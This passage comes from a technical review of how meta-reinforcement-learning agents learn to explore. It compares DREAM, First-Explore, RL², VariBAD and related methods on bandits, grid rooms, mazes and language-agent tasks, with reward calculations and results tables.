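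The kitchen task has three fridges, each holding one of four ingredients, which gives 64 possible kitchens. The agent has to put the recipe's two ingredients in a pot in the right order. It earns 0.25 for each of the four stages, and loses 0.1 at each time step and another 0.25 for picking up the wrong ingredient. DREAM's agent tried every fridge during exploration and then fetched the right ingredients directly. It also did so in the one kitchen that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training, though a single kitchen is a small test. E-RL² looked in the fridges only some of the time and earned 3.8 times less than DREAM, barely more than an agent that did not explore. IMPORT solved the task when it had the ID, but failed without it.

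### The sign behind the barrier

The hardest task is a 3D world that the agent sees as first-person images. It contains a key and a block in each of three colours, and the goal specifies whether to collect a key or a block. A sign on the wall reads "blue", "red" or "green", but the agent starts on the far side of a barrier and has to walk around it to see the word. The reward is 1 for collecting the right object, -1 for the wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

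Only DREAM's agent learned to read the sign and earn reward. The agents trained with end-to-end methods avoided all the objects and earned close to 0.

An agent that has not read the sign is better off collecting nothing. If the goal is a key, one of the three keys is right, so picking one at random has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Even an agent that has read the sign must choose correctly more than half the time to do better than collecting nothing. An untrained agent chooses correctly much less often than that, so training discourages it from collecting anything. Once it stops, reading the sign can't improve its reward. This trap is harder to escape than the one in the one-step bandit, where a wrong guess loses nothing.

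An agent could also average more than zero without reading the sign. In Farama Foundation's *Sign*, the version of the task now available to other researchers, an episode ends when the agent touches any object. If the exploration episode gives the same rewards but doesn't count them, the agent could test one colour there without penalty. It would be right a third of the time and gain 1 in the next episode, and otherwise it could leave the objects alone, for an average of 1/3. A posterior-sampling agent would test a colour in this way. The end-to-end agents earned close to 0, so they apparently did not learn even this simpler exploration.

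The sign shows one of only three words, so the agent has to tell three images apart and remember which one it saw, but does not need to be able to read in general. *Semantic HELM* (2023), which introduces a method that gives agents a memory people can read, tests this in a version of the same environment.

### Reading a floor plan

A later experiment, in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Suri and colleagues, 2023), made the reading harder and gave the agent another way to find its goal. In an office with twelve rooms, the agent gains 1 for entering the blue room and loses 0.1 per step. A floor plan, which the agent sees as an image, describes the blue room's location in words, such as "the second office in the third row". The agent can also find the room by checking every office during the exploration episode. Both strategies allow a perfect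 score because that episode does not count.

DREAM's agent walked to the floor plan, read it, then went to the right room. In a version where the plan was a picture, RL², VariBAD and IMPORT checked only some of the offices and often entered the wrong one.

The agent coped with descriptions it had not seen in training, and with an office whose rooms were twice as far apart. It did less well when a description chained two directions, as in "above the office left of" another office, and its training had included only chains of other lengths. It then found the right room about 37% of the time, but reached the right room or one next to it 80% of the time, so it had learned something about how the words fit together. The researchers had given the exploitation policy examples of the shortest path to the blue room, but the exploration policy had no examples to copy.

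In another experiment, separate DREAM agents trained on different numbers of office layouts, from 5 to 500. Those trained on 10 or more read the floor plan. The agent trained on 5 instead checked a few offices, which was enough to tell the five layouts apart, but this strategy failed in new offices. So agents visited the floor plan because it made the layout easier to identify, not simply because DREAM had taught them to like floor plans. Because each agent trained on a fixed number of layouts, we can't tell whether a single trained agent would switch strategies if the floor plan became less useful.

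### Looking for bugs

*Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (Liu, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of reward to grade simple ball-and-paddle games written by students. The agent plays a game, and a classifier then predicts which of eight errors the program contains. The agent earns reward when its play raises the probability the classifier assigns to the right answer.

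For example, 12% of the training programs had an error in which hitting the ball into the goal did not score a point. If the agent hits the ball into the goal and the score doesn't change, an ideal classifier's probability for the error rises from 0.12 to 1, and the reward is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. If the score goes up, the probability of a correct program rises from 0.88 to 1, for a reward of about 0.13. Hitting the ball into the goal again gives no further reward, and the agent learned to do so only once.

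This experiment gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of reward, because the researchers also trained a version of the system directly on its final accuracy, a method equivalent to RL². That version was 84.8% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the full system and 95.8% for human graders. The accuracy figures understate the difference, because most programs lack any given error and a system can score well by rarely reporting one. The version trained on accuracy found 38% of the errors, and the full system found 94%. Part of the improvement came from training a separate exploration policy for each error, since the system found only 69% with a single policy.

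### More recent methods

DREAM uses information during training that the finished agent will not have. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea differently, to train robots to move so that they can see what they need. During training, the networks that estimate how good the robot's actions are receive extra sensor readings, which improve their estimates. The robot's policy works without these readings, and its objective is still task reward, with no separate reward for gathering information.

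*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) uses a teacher that sees the full state of the environment to train a student that does not. Like DREAM, it starts from the premise that learning to gather information from rare rewards often takes an impractical amount of experience. But a teacher that knows which object is right has no reason to visit a sign. A student that only copied the teacher's actions would therefore skip the sign too, as posterior sampling does, so it matters that the student's objective is its own total reward.

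Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, are closer to DREAM because they reward exploration directly. Their agent earns one bonus for reaching situations that are new within its current lifetime and another for experiences that its model of the environment predicted badly. The experimenter can set how much the agent explores in a new task. Unlike DREAM's bottleneck, these bonuses don't separate useful facts from useless ones, so an agent that followed them alone might well ride the grey buses. Grigsby and colleagues tested their method on a grid with a hidden layout and on a simulated humanoid robot, so their scores can't be compared with DREAM's on the map or the sign.

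*Step-wise Policy for Rare-tool Knowledge (SPaRK)* (2025) borrows DREAM's separation of objectives to train language models to choose tools. It rewards both good answers and using a variety of tools. Variety is a cruder target than information, because a model can earn reward for using an unusual tool that gives it no information.

### What the detour costs the agent

DREAM's agent clearly visits the map for the information it reveals, because training selected the visit, rather than coming across it by wandering. But the agent gives up no reward that counts, because the objective leaves out the exploration episode's task reward. If that reward counted, opening three fridges in the kitchen would lose reward. In the sign task, counting it would hardly matter, since walking earns 0 wherever the agent goes.

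The only explicit penalty is for taking steps, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0 in the sign task. They also tried penalties of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 in all four tasks, and the agents came close to the best possible reward each time. These experiments therefore show little about how much reward an agent would give up to read a map.

They also give little evidence about whether the agent weighs the later benefit. The exploration policy never receives the task reward, so its training gives it no reason to treat a map differently when ten exploitation episodes follow than when none do. An ideal agent under a cumulative objective would give the number of later episodes a lot of weight. DREAM accounts for usefulness earlier, when the bottleneck determines which facts the code will contain. If a fact raises the reward too little compared with λ, the encoder should drop it, and the exploration policy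 then has no reason to look for it. Consistent with this, DREAM did well at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 but not at λ = 3.

E-RL² also ignores reward from the exploration episode, so lost reward can't explain why its agents ignored the map and the sign. Task IDs alone can't explain DREAM's success, because IMPORT also had them and failed. The evidence fits the circular dependence that Liu and colleagues describe, but they designed the tasks, averaged over only three training runs, and used their own versions of the other methods, including a VariBAD without its KL term. Their results show that task reward alone often fails to teach the detour within a few million steps, but not whether longer training or a different algorithm would succeed.

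## Training failures when exploration costs reward

Liu and colleagues left exploration reward out of the score, so their experiments can't show whether losing reward makes exploration harder to learn. Ben Norman and Jeff Clune tested this in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (NeurIPS 2024) by counting reward from every episode and comparing two versions of a task, one where exploring loses reward and one where it doesn't. They argue that RL² and similar methods can get stuck not exploring, however long training lasts.

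### How training removes exploration

Norman and Clune's argument applies to tasks where the best policy must give up some immediate reward to explore, and where exploring raises total reward only if the agent then uses what it finds well. Their example is a bandit with one arm that always gives the same reward, which is higher than the average arm's but lower than the best arm's.

Training starts from random weights, so the agent can't yet use what it finds. If it happens to pull the best arm, it is no more likely to pull that arm again than any other. Pulling unfamiliar arms therefore lowers its total reward, and training shifts it towards the sure arm. An agent that pulls only the sure arm gets no useful information, so it never gets the practice that would make exploring worthwhile.

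The agent is then at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would earn much more. Trying new arms lowers its reward unless it also repeats the good ones, and learning to repeat good arms doesn't help if it never finds one. Training discourages exploration here because exploring loses reward, whereas in the one-step bandit that Liu and colleagues used to illustrate their circular dependence, exploring only fails to help at first.

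Learning to use information can be hard even when the agent gives up no reward to get it. *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction* (Stoican, 2026) reports that adapting to a task is harder than previously assumed, even when the agent has full information about it.

### A sure arm that gives 0.5 or nothing

The experiment uses a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. Arm 1 always gives the same reward, which is 0.5 in the costly version and 0 in the free version. The other nine arms have average payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds some noise.

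At the start, an untried arm has an expected reward of 0, so trying one gives up 0.5 in the costly version and nothing in the free version. An ideal agent should still explore in the costly version. The best of the nine arms pays about 1.49 on average, so an agent that knew which arm was best would earn about 149, compared with 50 from the sure arm. Ignoring noise, a new arm pays more than the sure arm about 31% of the time. If the agent returns to the new arm only in those cases, it gains an average of about 0.2 on each later pull, recovering the lost 0.5 after three pulls.

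The table shows average total reward over five training runs for this bandit and for the two tasks described below. HyperX is a variant of VariBAD that adds a bonus for reaching new situations and reduces the bonus to zero by the end of training.

| Method | Bandit, costly | Bandit, free | Rooms, costly | Rooms, free | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
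| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

In the costly version, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the sure arm and earned exactly 50. The average implies that the fifth earned about 80. In the free version, RL² earned slightly more than UCB.

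The costly version offers more reward than the free one, so an agent could ignore arm 1's payoff, play as it would in the free version, and earn at least as much. An RL² network can therefore represent a policy that earns 117.9 or more in the costly bandit, but training did not find it. Norman and Clune also searched for good RL² training settings separately for each version, an advantage they did not give First-Explore.

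The sure arm also reduces the most an agent can gain by exploring, from about 149 to about 99. That is still twice what the sure arm earns in total, so the smaller incentive is unlikely to explain the collapse.

Thompson sampling never pulled the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' bandit, but it does well in this experiment because any untried arm might be the best. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent gives up reward to try uncertain options, not whether it would choose an action that is useful only for its information.

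### Rooms with treasures and traps

Norman and Clune's second task puts eight hidden objects in the standard 9 by 9 dark room and gives the agent nine steps per episode. Stepping on an object gives the agent that object's value, once per episode. The agent can also stay still, which gives 0 if it is not on an object.

In the costly version, the values are spread evenly between −4 and 2, so two thirds of the objects are traps and an unknown object gives −1 on average. A good object gives 1 on average each time the agent returns. If the agent visits an unknown object and then returns to it n times only if it is good, the expected total is

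−1 + n/3

The visit is worthwhile only if the agent could return more than three times. In a ten-episode run, an agent that explores in the first episode therefore has to use what it found in more than three of the remaining nine. In the free version, the values range from 0 to 2 and an unknown object gives 1 on average, so exploring raises reward immediately.

RL² and VariBAD rarely moved in the costly rooms, but they moved consistently in the free rooms and earned much more there. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the two bandits, because the free rooms contain more reward and lifetimes there lasted six episodes instead of ten.

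Norman and Clune also tried milder traps, always with ten episodes. When the lowest value was about −2.83, an unknown object gave −0.41 on average, but one visit was worthwhile if the agent could return more than once. RL² earned 0.4, VariBAD 0.7 and HyperX 0.8, while First-Explore earned 4.4. Even this modest expected loss was therefore enough to prevent most exploration.

Longer training did not help. RL² and VariBAD almost immediately settled on staying still. HyperX's reward rose slowly towards zero, but only because its exploration bonus faded and the agent stopped walking into traps. Training HyperX for ten times as long, or a tenth as long, gave the same pattern.

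### A maze with unmarked traps

The third task is a set of randomly generated mazes, each with three goals. Each goal has a 0.3 probability of being a treasure worth 1 and is otherwise a trap worth −1. The agent receives 15 distance measurements, which show where goals are but not whether they are treasures or traps. It has four episodes, and in each one only the first goal it reaches counts.

An agent gives up 0.4 on average by visiting an unknown goal, and each remaining episode adds 0.3 to the expected gain. Trying a new goal is therefore worth 0.5 in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. An ideal agent tries a goal in the first episode and, if it is a trap, tries another in the second. It earns at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

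All the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly 0. Four of the five HyperX agents moved little.

This task has no version without an expected loss from exploring, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from that loss and how much from the difficulty of navigating to goals and remembering them. An agent that could find goals but not remember them would also do best to avoid them. Raising the share of treasures to 70% would help separate the two causes, because an unknown goal would then be worth 0.4 on average.

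### Training two policies and combining them later

First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. They share every transformer layer except the last. The explore policy plays an episode in a new task, then the exploit policy plays one using everything seen during exploration. The policies keep alternating, but the algorithm discards the experience from the exploitation episodes.

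The training algorithm marks an exploitation episode as good if it matches or beats the best exploitation score so far in that lifetime. It marks an exploration episode as good if the exploitation episode that follows beats that score. It then trains a copy of the network to imitate the actions in the good episodes, and periodically replaces the original with the copy.

An exploration episode that loses a lot of reward can still count as good, so training doesn't push an agent that can't yet exploit to stop exploring. Poor exploitation still makes the training signal noisy, but random exploration occasionally leads to a better result that the algorithm can learn from.

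The reward lost to exploration matters only after training. The agent then explores for k episodes and exploits for the remaining n − k. The experimenter tries different values of k on new tasks and keeps the one with the highest average total reward, without retraining the agent. E-RL², by contrast, requires the designer to choose the number of exploratory episodes before training.

In the bandit, where each pull is an episode, First-Explore's average reward jumped from near 0 to near the maximum after about ten pulls. Its total reward was 127.7, so if the first ten pulls averaged zero, the other 90 averaged about 1.42. In the costly rooms, First-Explore explored for two episodes and earned 2.0. Norman and Clune calculate that an agent that explored perfectly for one episode and then only exploited could earn at most 1.78.

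First-Explore and RL² differ in their networks and training algorithms, so the gap between them does not show that separate policies caused the improvement. First-Explore also did better in the versions where exploring did not require giving up reward. It trained for longer in the rooms and the maze, though the other methods had stopped improving. RL²'s own reward dropped between the two bandits, which is better evidence that the expected loss from exploring caused its failure.

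First-Explore gives up reward to gather useful information, but neither of its policies is trained to trade one against the other. The explore policy's training does not penalize lost reward, and the exploit policy is not trained to explore. The experimenter makes this trade-off by choosing k, the number of explore episodes to run before exploiting.

### Safety and other limits

Because First-Explore explores without regard to lost reward, it is also potentially unsafe. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe and endangers people or damages the kitchen, even though it receives negative reward for doing so. Choosing k after training gives only limited protection, because even if the harm from exploring lowers reward enough to make the best k zero, the robot has already explored during training. Norman and Clune suggest a separate penalty for unsafe actions,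 and note that many tasks, such as simulated ones, carry no such risk.

The explore policy is also short-sighted, because it is trained to improve only the next exploitation episode. Norman and Clune describe someone who explores a plain over four days, starting from its centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain, but the explorer must then cross old ground on later days. Rewarding exploration for its effect on all later exploitation episodes might fix this.

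Switching from exploring to exploiting at a fixed point also loses reward. In the maze, the ideal agent explores a second time only if its first goal was a trap. An agent that always explores once and then exploits can earn at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5, so First-Explore's 0.47 may be close to the best its design allows. Norman and Clune propose learning when to switch. They do not claim that First-Explore trains efficiently, and they note that harder tasks may need very long memories.

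### Why the informative arm did not cause the same failure

Wang and colleagues' network, trained on total reward alone, learned to pull the informative arm, although doing so gave up more immediate reward than exploring does in the costly bandit. The table compares the two tasks. The figures for recovering the lost reward and for the best arm are rough calculations that ignore noise and discounting. The best-arm figures also leave out the reward lost while exploring the costly bandit.

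| | Informative arm | Costly bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward given up on the first exploratory pull | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Pulls per lifetime | 5 | 100 |
| Total if the agent never uses information | 7.0 | 50 |
| Total with the best use of information | 20.55 | under 149 |
| Later pulls needed to repay the first exploratory pull | 1 | 3 |
| Share of later pulls that must go to the best arm before exploring is worthwhile | 16% | 38% |

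The most likely explanation for the difference is that the clue was easier to learn to use. The size of the gain can't explain it, since good use of information can roughly triple the total in both tasks. The explanation is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have varied these features one at a time.

In Wang and colleagues' task, one noiseless payoff identifies the correct arm, and the network only has to match each of ten possible payoffs to an arm. A single correct pull afterwards more than makes up for the reward lost to get this information. In the costly bandit, the agent has to compare noisy payoffs from up to nine arms and remember which was best, and the benefit of exploring is spread over many pulls.

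Tasks in which the agent must give up reward to explore also let it avoid information completely. An agent that always pulls the sure arm, stands still or turns on the spot learns nothing about its current task. In the bandit of Wang and colleagues, an agent that avoids arm 11 still has to choose among ten arms, one of which gives a reward of 5. It can learn to return to an arm that gave a high reward, which may make it easier to learn what the clue from arm 11 means.

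The independent bandits of Duan and colleagues also have no safe arm to fall back on. All the arms look equally good at first, so exploring gives up reward only after the agent has found a good arm, and by then it has had practice repeating one. This may be why their RL² agents learned to give up some reward to explore. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* likewise reports that training on reward alone produced exploration in three-armed bandits, provided the agent faced each task for long enough and could remember enough of it.

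The entropy bonus probably helped Wang and colleagues' network too, but only while the bonus had a high weight. At the starting weight of 1, the best policy for an agent that can't use the clue still pulls arm 11 on about 4% of first pulls, which is often enough to learn what the clue means. At a weight of 0.1, it does so on about one first pull in 50,000. The network therefore probably had to learn the clue's meaning before the bonus became small.

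A bonus that fades is not enough by itself, since HyperX had one and still failed. The bonus helps only if the agent learns to exploit before it fades, which is easier in a task with a one-step clue than in a room full of traps.

Norman and Clune plot all five training runs, while Wang and colleagues plot their best-performing agents. One RL² run in the costly bandit did partly move away from the sure arm, so plotting only the best of many runs might have made RL² look better on that task.

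Adding a twelfth arm that always gives 1.5 to the bandit of Wang and colleagues would test part of this explanation. Pulling arm 11 first would give up 0.95 in immediate reward instead of 0.85. An ideal agent would still pull it, because doing so earns 20.55 in total, compared with 7.5 from always pulling the twelfth arm. If networks trained on this version stopped using arm 11, the likely cause would be the addition of a safe option that reveals nothing.

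The same failure might affect larger systems such as AdA. Norman and Clune point out that, according to the AdA team, the agent always maximised reward in its current trial. They suggest that AdA's success may depend on tasks that don't require it to give up reward early, but they did not test this.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a replication or rebuttal of these paired experiments. Later methods mostly try to remove the loss of reward from training or let the designer control it.

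Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the highest return it would get over several attempts, so a bad attempt does little harm if another goes well. In the costly bandit, two attempts with the sure arm score 0.5, while one attempt with the sure arm and one with an untried arm score about 0.7 on average, ignoring noise. This rewards exploration even if the agent has not learned to exploit what it finds, because the score counts only the better attempt. Their agents explored without a bonus in two sets of simulated games, but these were ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, not tests of adapting to a new task with frozen weights.

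Researchers training language models face the same choice of objective. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, which trains a model over several episodes of the same task. In Minesweeper, this training produced more varied attempts and more successes than training on single episodes. The added variety does not show that the model gives up reward for information, since random exploration also makes attempts more varied.

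Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGE* for emphasising the last episode's reward instead of the cumulative reward that LaMer uses. They train a 4-billion-parameter model on three episodes per task and reward each episode for its improvement over the one before. Without discounting, these improvements would add up to the last episode's reward, so a poor first episode would not lower the total. But they discount later episodes by a factor of 0.6, so success in the first episode still earns some credit.

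MAGE solved 77.3% of box-pushing puzzles, compared with 68.8% for LaMer, and all of its online shopping tasks, compared with 70.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to deliberate probing in early episodes. Their success measure counts a task as solved from the model's first success onward, so it can only rise across episodes, and a low start and high finish do not show that the model gave up early reward. They also did not compare tasks where exploring loses reward with otherwise identical tasks where it doesn't.

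Grigsby and colleagues distinguish methods in which the designer decides how much early reward to sacrifice from those in which the policy learns it. In their own agent, the designer makes part of this decision by setting the weight of the exploration bonus for each new task. If such an agent gives up reward to explore, its behavior may reflect the experimenter's judgement of what the information is worth, as with First-Explore's choice of k.

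## Changing the horizon and the value of information

An ideal agent gives up more reward for information when it has more time to use it, and none when it has no time left. Most of the experiments so far can't show whether trained agents do the same. For example, *First-Explore, then Exploit* varied whether exploring loses reward, but not how long the results of exploring stay useful. A few experiments do vary the horizon, and one varies how much the information is worth.

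### Learning when not to learn

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a two-armed bandit. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other, uncertain arm has an average reward μ, which is drawn anew for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull of this arm adds noise with standard deviation σ_l.

They varied the number of pulls T, the spread σ_p and the noise σ_l. A larger spread makes the uncertain arm more likely to be the better one in a given lifetime. With more noise, the agent needs more pulls to find out whether it is, so they treat σ_l as a measure of task complexity.

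In every condition, the first pull of the uncertain arm gives up an expected reward of 1.

To predict when exploring repays that loss, Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the uncertain arm n times and then stays with whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × E[ μ × p(μ̂ > 0) ]

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate favours the uncertain arm. The first part is the reward lost by exploring, and the rest is what the agent gains on its remaining pulls. They calculated the best n for each combination of T, σ_p and σ_l.

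The table shows the shortest lifetime in which this plan earns more than always pulling the sure arm, for four combinations.

| Spread between tasks (σ_p) | Noise in each payoff (σ_l) | Shortest lifetime in which exploring is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 pulls |
| 2 | 2 | 7 pulls |
| 1 | 1 | 41 pulls |
| 1 | 2 | 164 pulls |

With a spread of 0.5 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, exploring is never worthwhile. Even if one pull revealed μ exactly, knowing it would add only about 0.4 to the total reward, and the agent gives up 1 to make the pull. An agent may therefore do better without learning if the tasks are too alike or if learning would take too much of its lifetime.

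An ideal agent would not exactly follow this prediction, because it would stop exploring after a very bad first payoff and continue after a promising one. The published derivation also seems to mistakenly use the agent's remaining uncertainty about μ as the variance of μ̂. Both issues make exploring look less worthwhile than it is, so the true boundary probably lies at somewhat shorter lifetimes.

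Lange and Sprekeler then trained RL² networks with 48 recurrent units on the same combinations of spread and noise. The networks received their last action, their last reward and a clock. In the test, μ was always −1, so the number of times a network pulled the uncertain arm equaled, on average, the reward it lost by exploring.

The results, averaged over 100 test lifetimes and five training runs, resemble the predictions. The networks explored in some conditions and always pulled the sure arm in others, even in lifetimes where the uncertain arm was better. As predicted, they explored in more conditions when lifetimes were longer.

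The networks stopped exploring when the information would not make up for the lost reward, which rules out some simpler explanations. With a spread of 1, posterior sampling would choose the uncertain arm on about 16% of first pulls regardless of the lifetime, because that is how often the arm is better. An agent that sought information for its own sake would have kept exploring.

But each network trained on only one lifetime length, so none had to judge how much time it had. The review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) lists as an advantage of this method that researchers only have to change the environment and retrain, whereas traditional models need a new ideal agent designed by hand. Because each lifetime length had its own network, though, the results show that training produces exploration where it is worthwhile and removes it where it isn't, but not that any one network weighs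 the reward it gives up against the time it has left.

### Networks near the boundary

Close to the boundary, exploring and not exploring earn about the same. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on a single condition just inside the region where exploring is better, changing only the random starting point. Some networks never explored, and the others varied widely in how many exploratory pulls they made. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly.

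The formula explains why two kinds of network appear. Suppose the spread is 1, the noise is 1.5 and the lifetime is 100 pulls. Compared with never exploring, the expected total changes as follows:

| Exploratory pulls | Change in expected total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 |
| 2 | +0.17 |
| 3 | +0.18 |
| 4 | −0.12 |

Pulling a noisy arm once reveals too little to make up for the reward lost, but pulling it two or three times reveals enough. A network that never explores is therefore at a local optimum, because exploring slightly would reduce its reward. The most it could gain from exploring is also tiny compared with the noise in its rewards, which provides little signal for training.

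This makes averages misleading. If half of the networks never explore and the other half explore six times, no network explores the average of three times. For this reason, Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from pooled networks.

The training schedule may be part of the reason RL² failed in Norman and Clune's costly bandit. Exploring there could earn far more than the sure arm, so being close to the boundary can't explain the failure. Lange and Sprekeler raised the discount factor from 0.4 to 0.999 over training and report that starting with a high value often hindered learning. At 0.4, all later pulls together count for less than one immediate pull, so the networks faced a very short horizon first and the full one only later. Lange and Sprekeler also found it important to reward varied choices early in training and to reduce that bonus gradually.

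### Searching when a safe reward is available

In the grid worlds and mazes described earlier, an agent searching for a goal had no better way to earn reward in the meantime. Lange and Sprekeler built a 6 by 6 grid where searching means giving up trips to a small reward that is always in the same place. A medium reward is in one of five places and a large reward in one of eleven, and both move between lifetimes. The agent can't see any of the rewards. After it reaches one, it returns to its starting corner and can collect the same reward again.

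Networks trained on short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large reward. The published examples use training lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps. The theory predicts this pattern, here in a task where exploring takes several steps. However, Lange and Sprekeler report visits and total reward rather than the reward lost in each search.

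They also found that the networks went to the small reward when too few steps remained in a lifetime to reach the better one they had been collecting. A single trained network can therefore take its remaining time into account when it chooses between known rewards. This is simpler than deciding whether to search, because the network only has to estimate whether it can arrive in time.

### Giving a trained agent more or less time

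An experimenter can test whether an agent adjusts its exploration to its horizon by changing the horizon after training. Lange and Sprekeler did this in the grid. Their networks earned less reward per step the further the test lifetime was from the training lifetime. A network trained on short lifetimes kept to the small reward even when it had time to find a better one.

These networks were trained on only one lifetime length, so their training did not reward adjusting exploration to lifetime length. A fairer test uses an agent trained on several lengths and told which one applies. DeepMind's AdA meets both conditions because its training lifetimes had one to six trials and its input included information about the number of trials.

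In an appendix, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares AdA's first-trial scores on new tasks when it had one trial and when it had eight. If AdA gave up reward early to do better later, its first-trial score should have been lower with the longer horizon of eight trials, but the scores were the same. AdA also matched an agent trained only on single trials, so it probably gave up little or no reward to explore in either case.

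The team suggests that giving up early reward may not be worthwhile in their tasks, or that the training may have discouraged it, because AdA's objective counted reward from every trial and discounted later rewards. The comparison also can't detect exploration that loses no reward. When it had eight trials, AdA could have tried different objects in the first one and still earned as much.

### Repeating the same task for longer

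Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts varied the horizon more directly in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). They propose that an agent trained only on reward will explore if three conditions hold: the task repeats, so that what the agent learns stays useful; the agent remembers earlier episodes; and training credits an action for the reward it leads to in later episodes. They removed each condition in turn.

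The agent is Llama 3.2, a transformer language model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Its training includes no reward for novelty or variety.

The agent faces each task for a block of episodes. After every episode, the task changes with probability 1/n, so a block lasts n episodes on average. Training estimates the value of the last action in an episode as

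reward + γ × (highest estimated value at the start of the next episode)

where γ is the discount factor between episodes, usually 0.9. If the block ends, the estimate contains only the reward. An informative action can therefore get credit for the better choices it makes possible later. Setting γ to 0 removes this credit.

The experiments used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0, where each episode is a single pull, and versions of Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes. In Frozen Lake, an agent that reaches the goal in t steps earns 1/t. The map changes only between blocks.

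The table shows the scores for different block lengths. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as random choice, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knew the task. The second column shows how many later episodes count, on average, after discounting and allowing for the chance that the block ends.

| Average block | Later episodes that count | Bandit: ε-greedy | Bandit: Thompson sampling | Bandit: transformer | Frozen Lake: transformer |
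|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.7 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs repeated tasks, but these scores don't show that the transformer explored less in shorter blocks, as an ideal agent would. With shorter blocks, any agent has less time to use what it learns, and when the task changes after every pull, no agent can do better than chance. Thompson sampling ignores block length, yet its score fell by about as much as the transformer's.

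The memory results raise the same problem. In the bandit, the transformer scored 0.704 when it could look back over 1,024 tokens (the units in which it reads its record), 0.792 with 256, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where an episode takes up more tokens, its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256. An agent that can't remember its results can't use them, so its score would fall whether or not it had explored.

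Rentschler and Roberts chose total reward as their main measure because agents that explore should find better strategies. But agents can sometimes earn a lot without exploring. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues study problems such as stock control, where the uncertainty comes from things the agent's actions don't affect, such as customer demand. Greedy methods have long worked well on these problems. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* argues that an agent's reward is not enough to judge its exploration. It separates the reward an agent loses by failing to find good options from the reward it loses by failing to use them.

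For Frozen Lake, Rentschler and Roberts also measured where the agent went. On one map, it spent about 9% of its time in holes in the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode onwards, so it had learned to avoid them. It spent 85% of its time in the early episodes on its starting square and the one next to it, and reached distant squares only later, although Rentschler and Roberts describe the early episodes as wide exploration. In some trials it walked into walls repeatedly, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

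As in the earlier mazes, the agent could give up reward only by looking for a shorter route after finding the goal. The trials in which it stopped exploring suggest that it often didn't look.

The training data also matter. Rentschler and Roberts trained the transformer only on records of random actions. This may have helped it avoid the failure that Norman and Clune describe, because the informative actions stayed in the data whatever the agent preferred. Rentschler and Roberts also filled the transformer's memory with the results of random actions before each test. If any of these came from the task it was about to face, the agent started with information it had not chosen to gather.

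### Exploration without credit for later reward

When γ is set to 0 in the bandit, the transformer learns to predict only the immediate reward from each arm and picks the arm with the highest prediction, so training does not reward giving up immediate reward for information. Rentschler and Roberts report that the transformer still explored, without an appreciable loss of performance, although they had expected exploration to disappear. They give no score for this version. In Frozen Lake, setting γ to 0 lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above random choice.

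They explain the bandit result with what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling needs random draws from the agent's beliefs, but an ordinary network predicts only an average, so it has no distribution to sample from. However, a transformer's predictions may also depend on irrelevant details of the long record it reads, such as the order of earlier results. When it has little evidence about an arm, these details could push its prediction up or down almost at random. As evidence accumulates, the predictions settle and the agent chooses the same arm more consistently.

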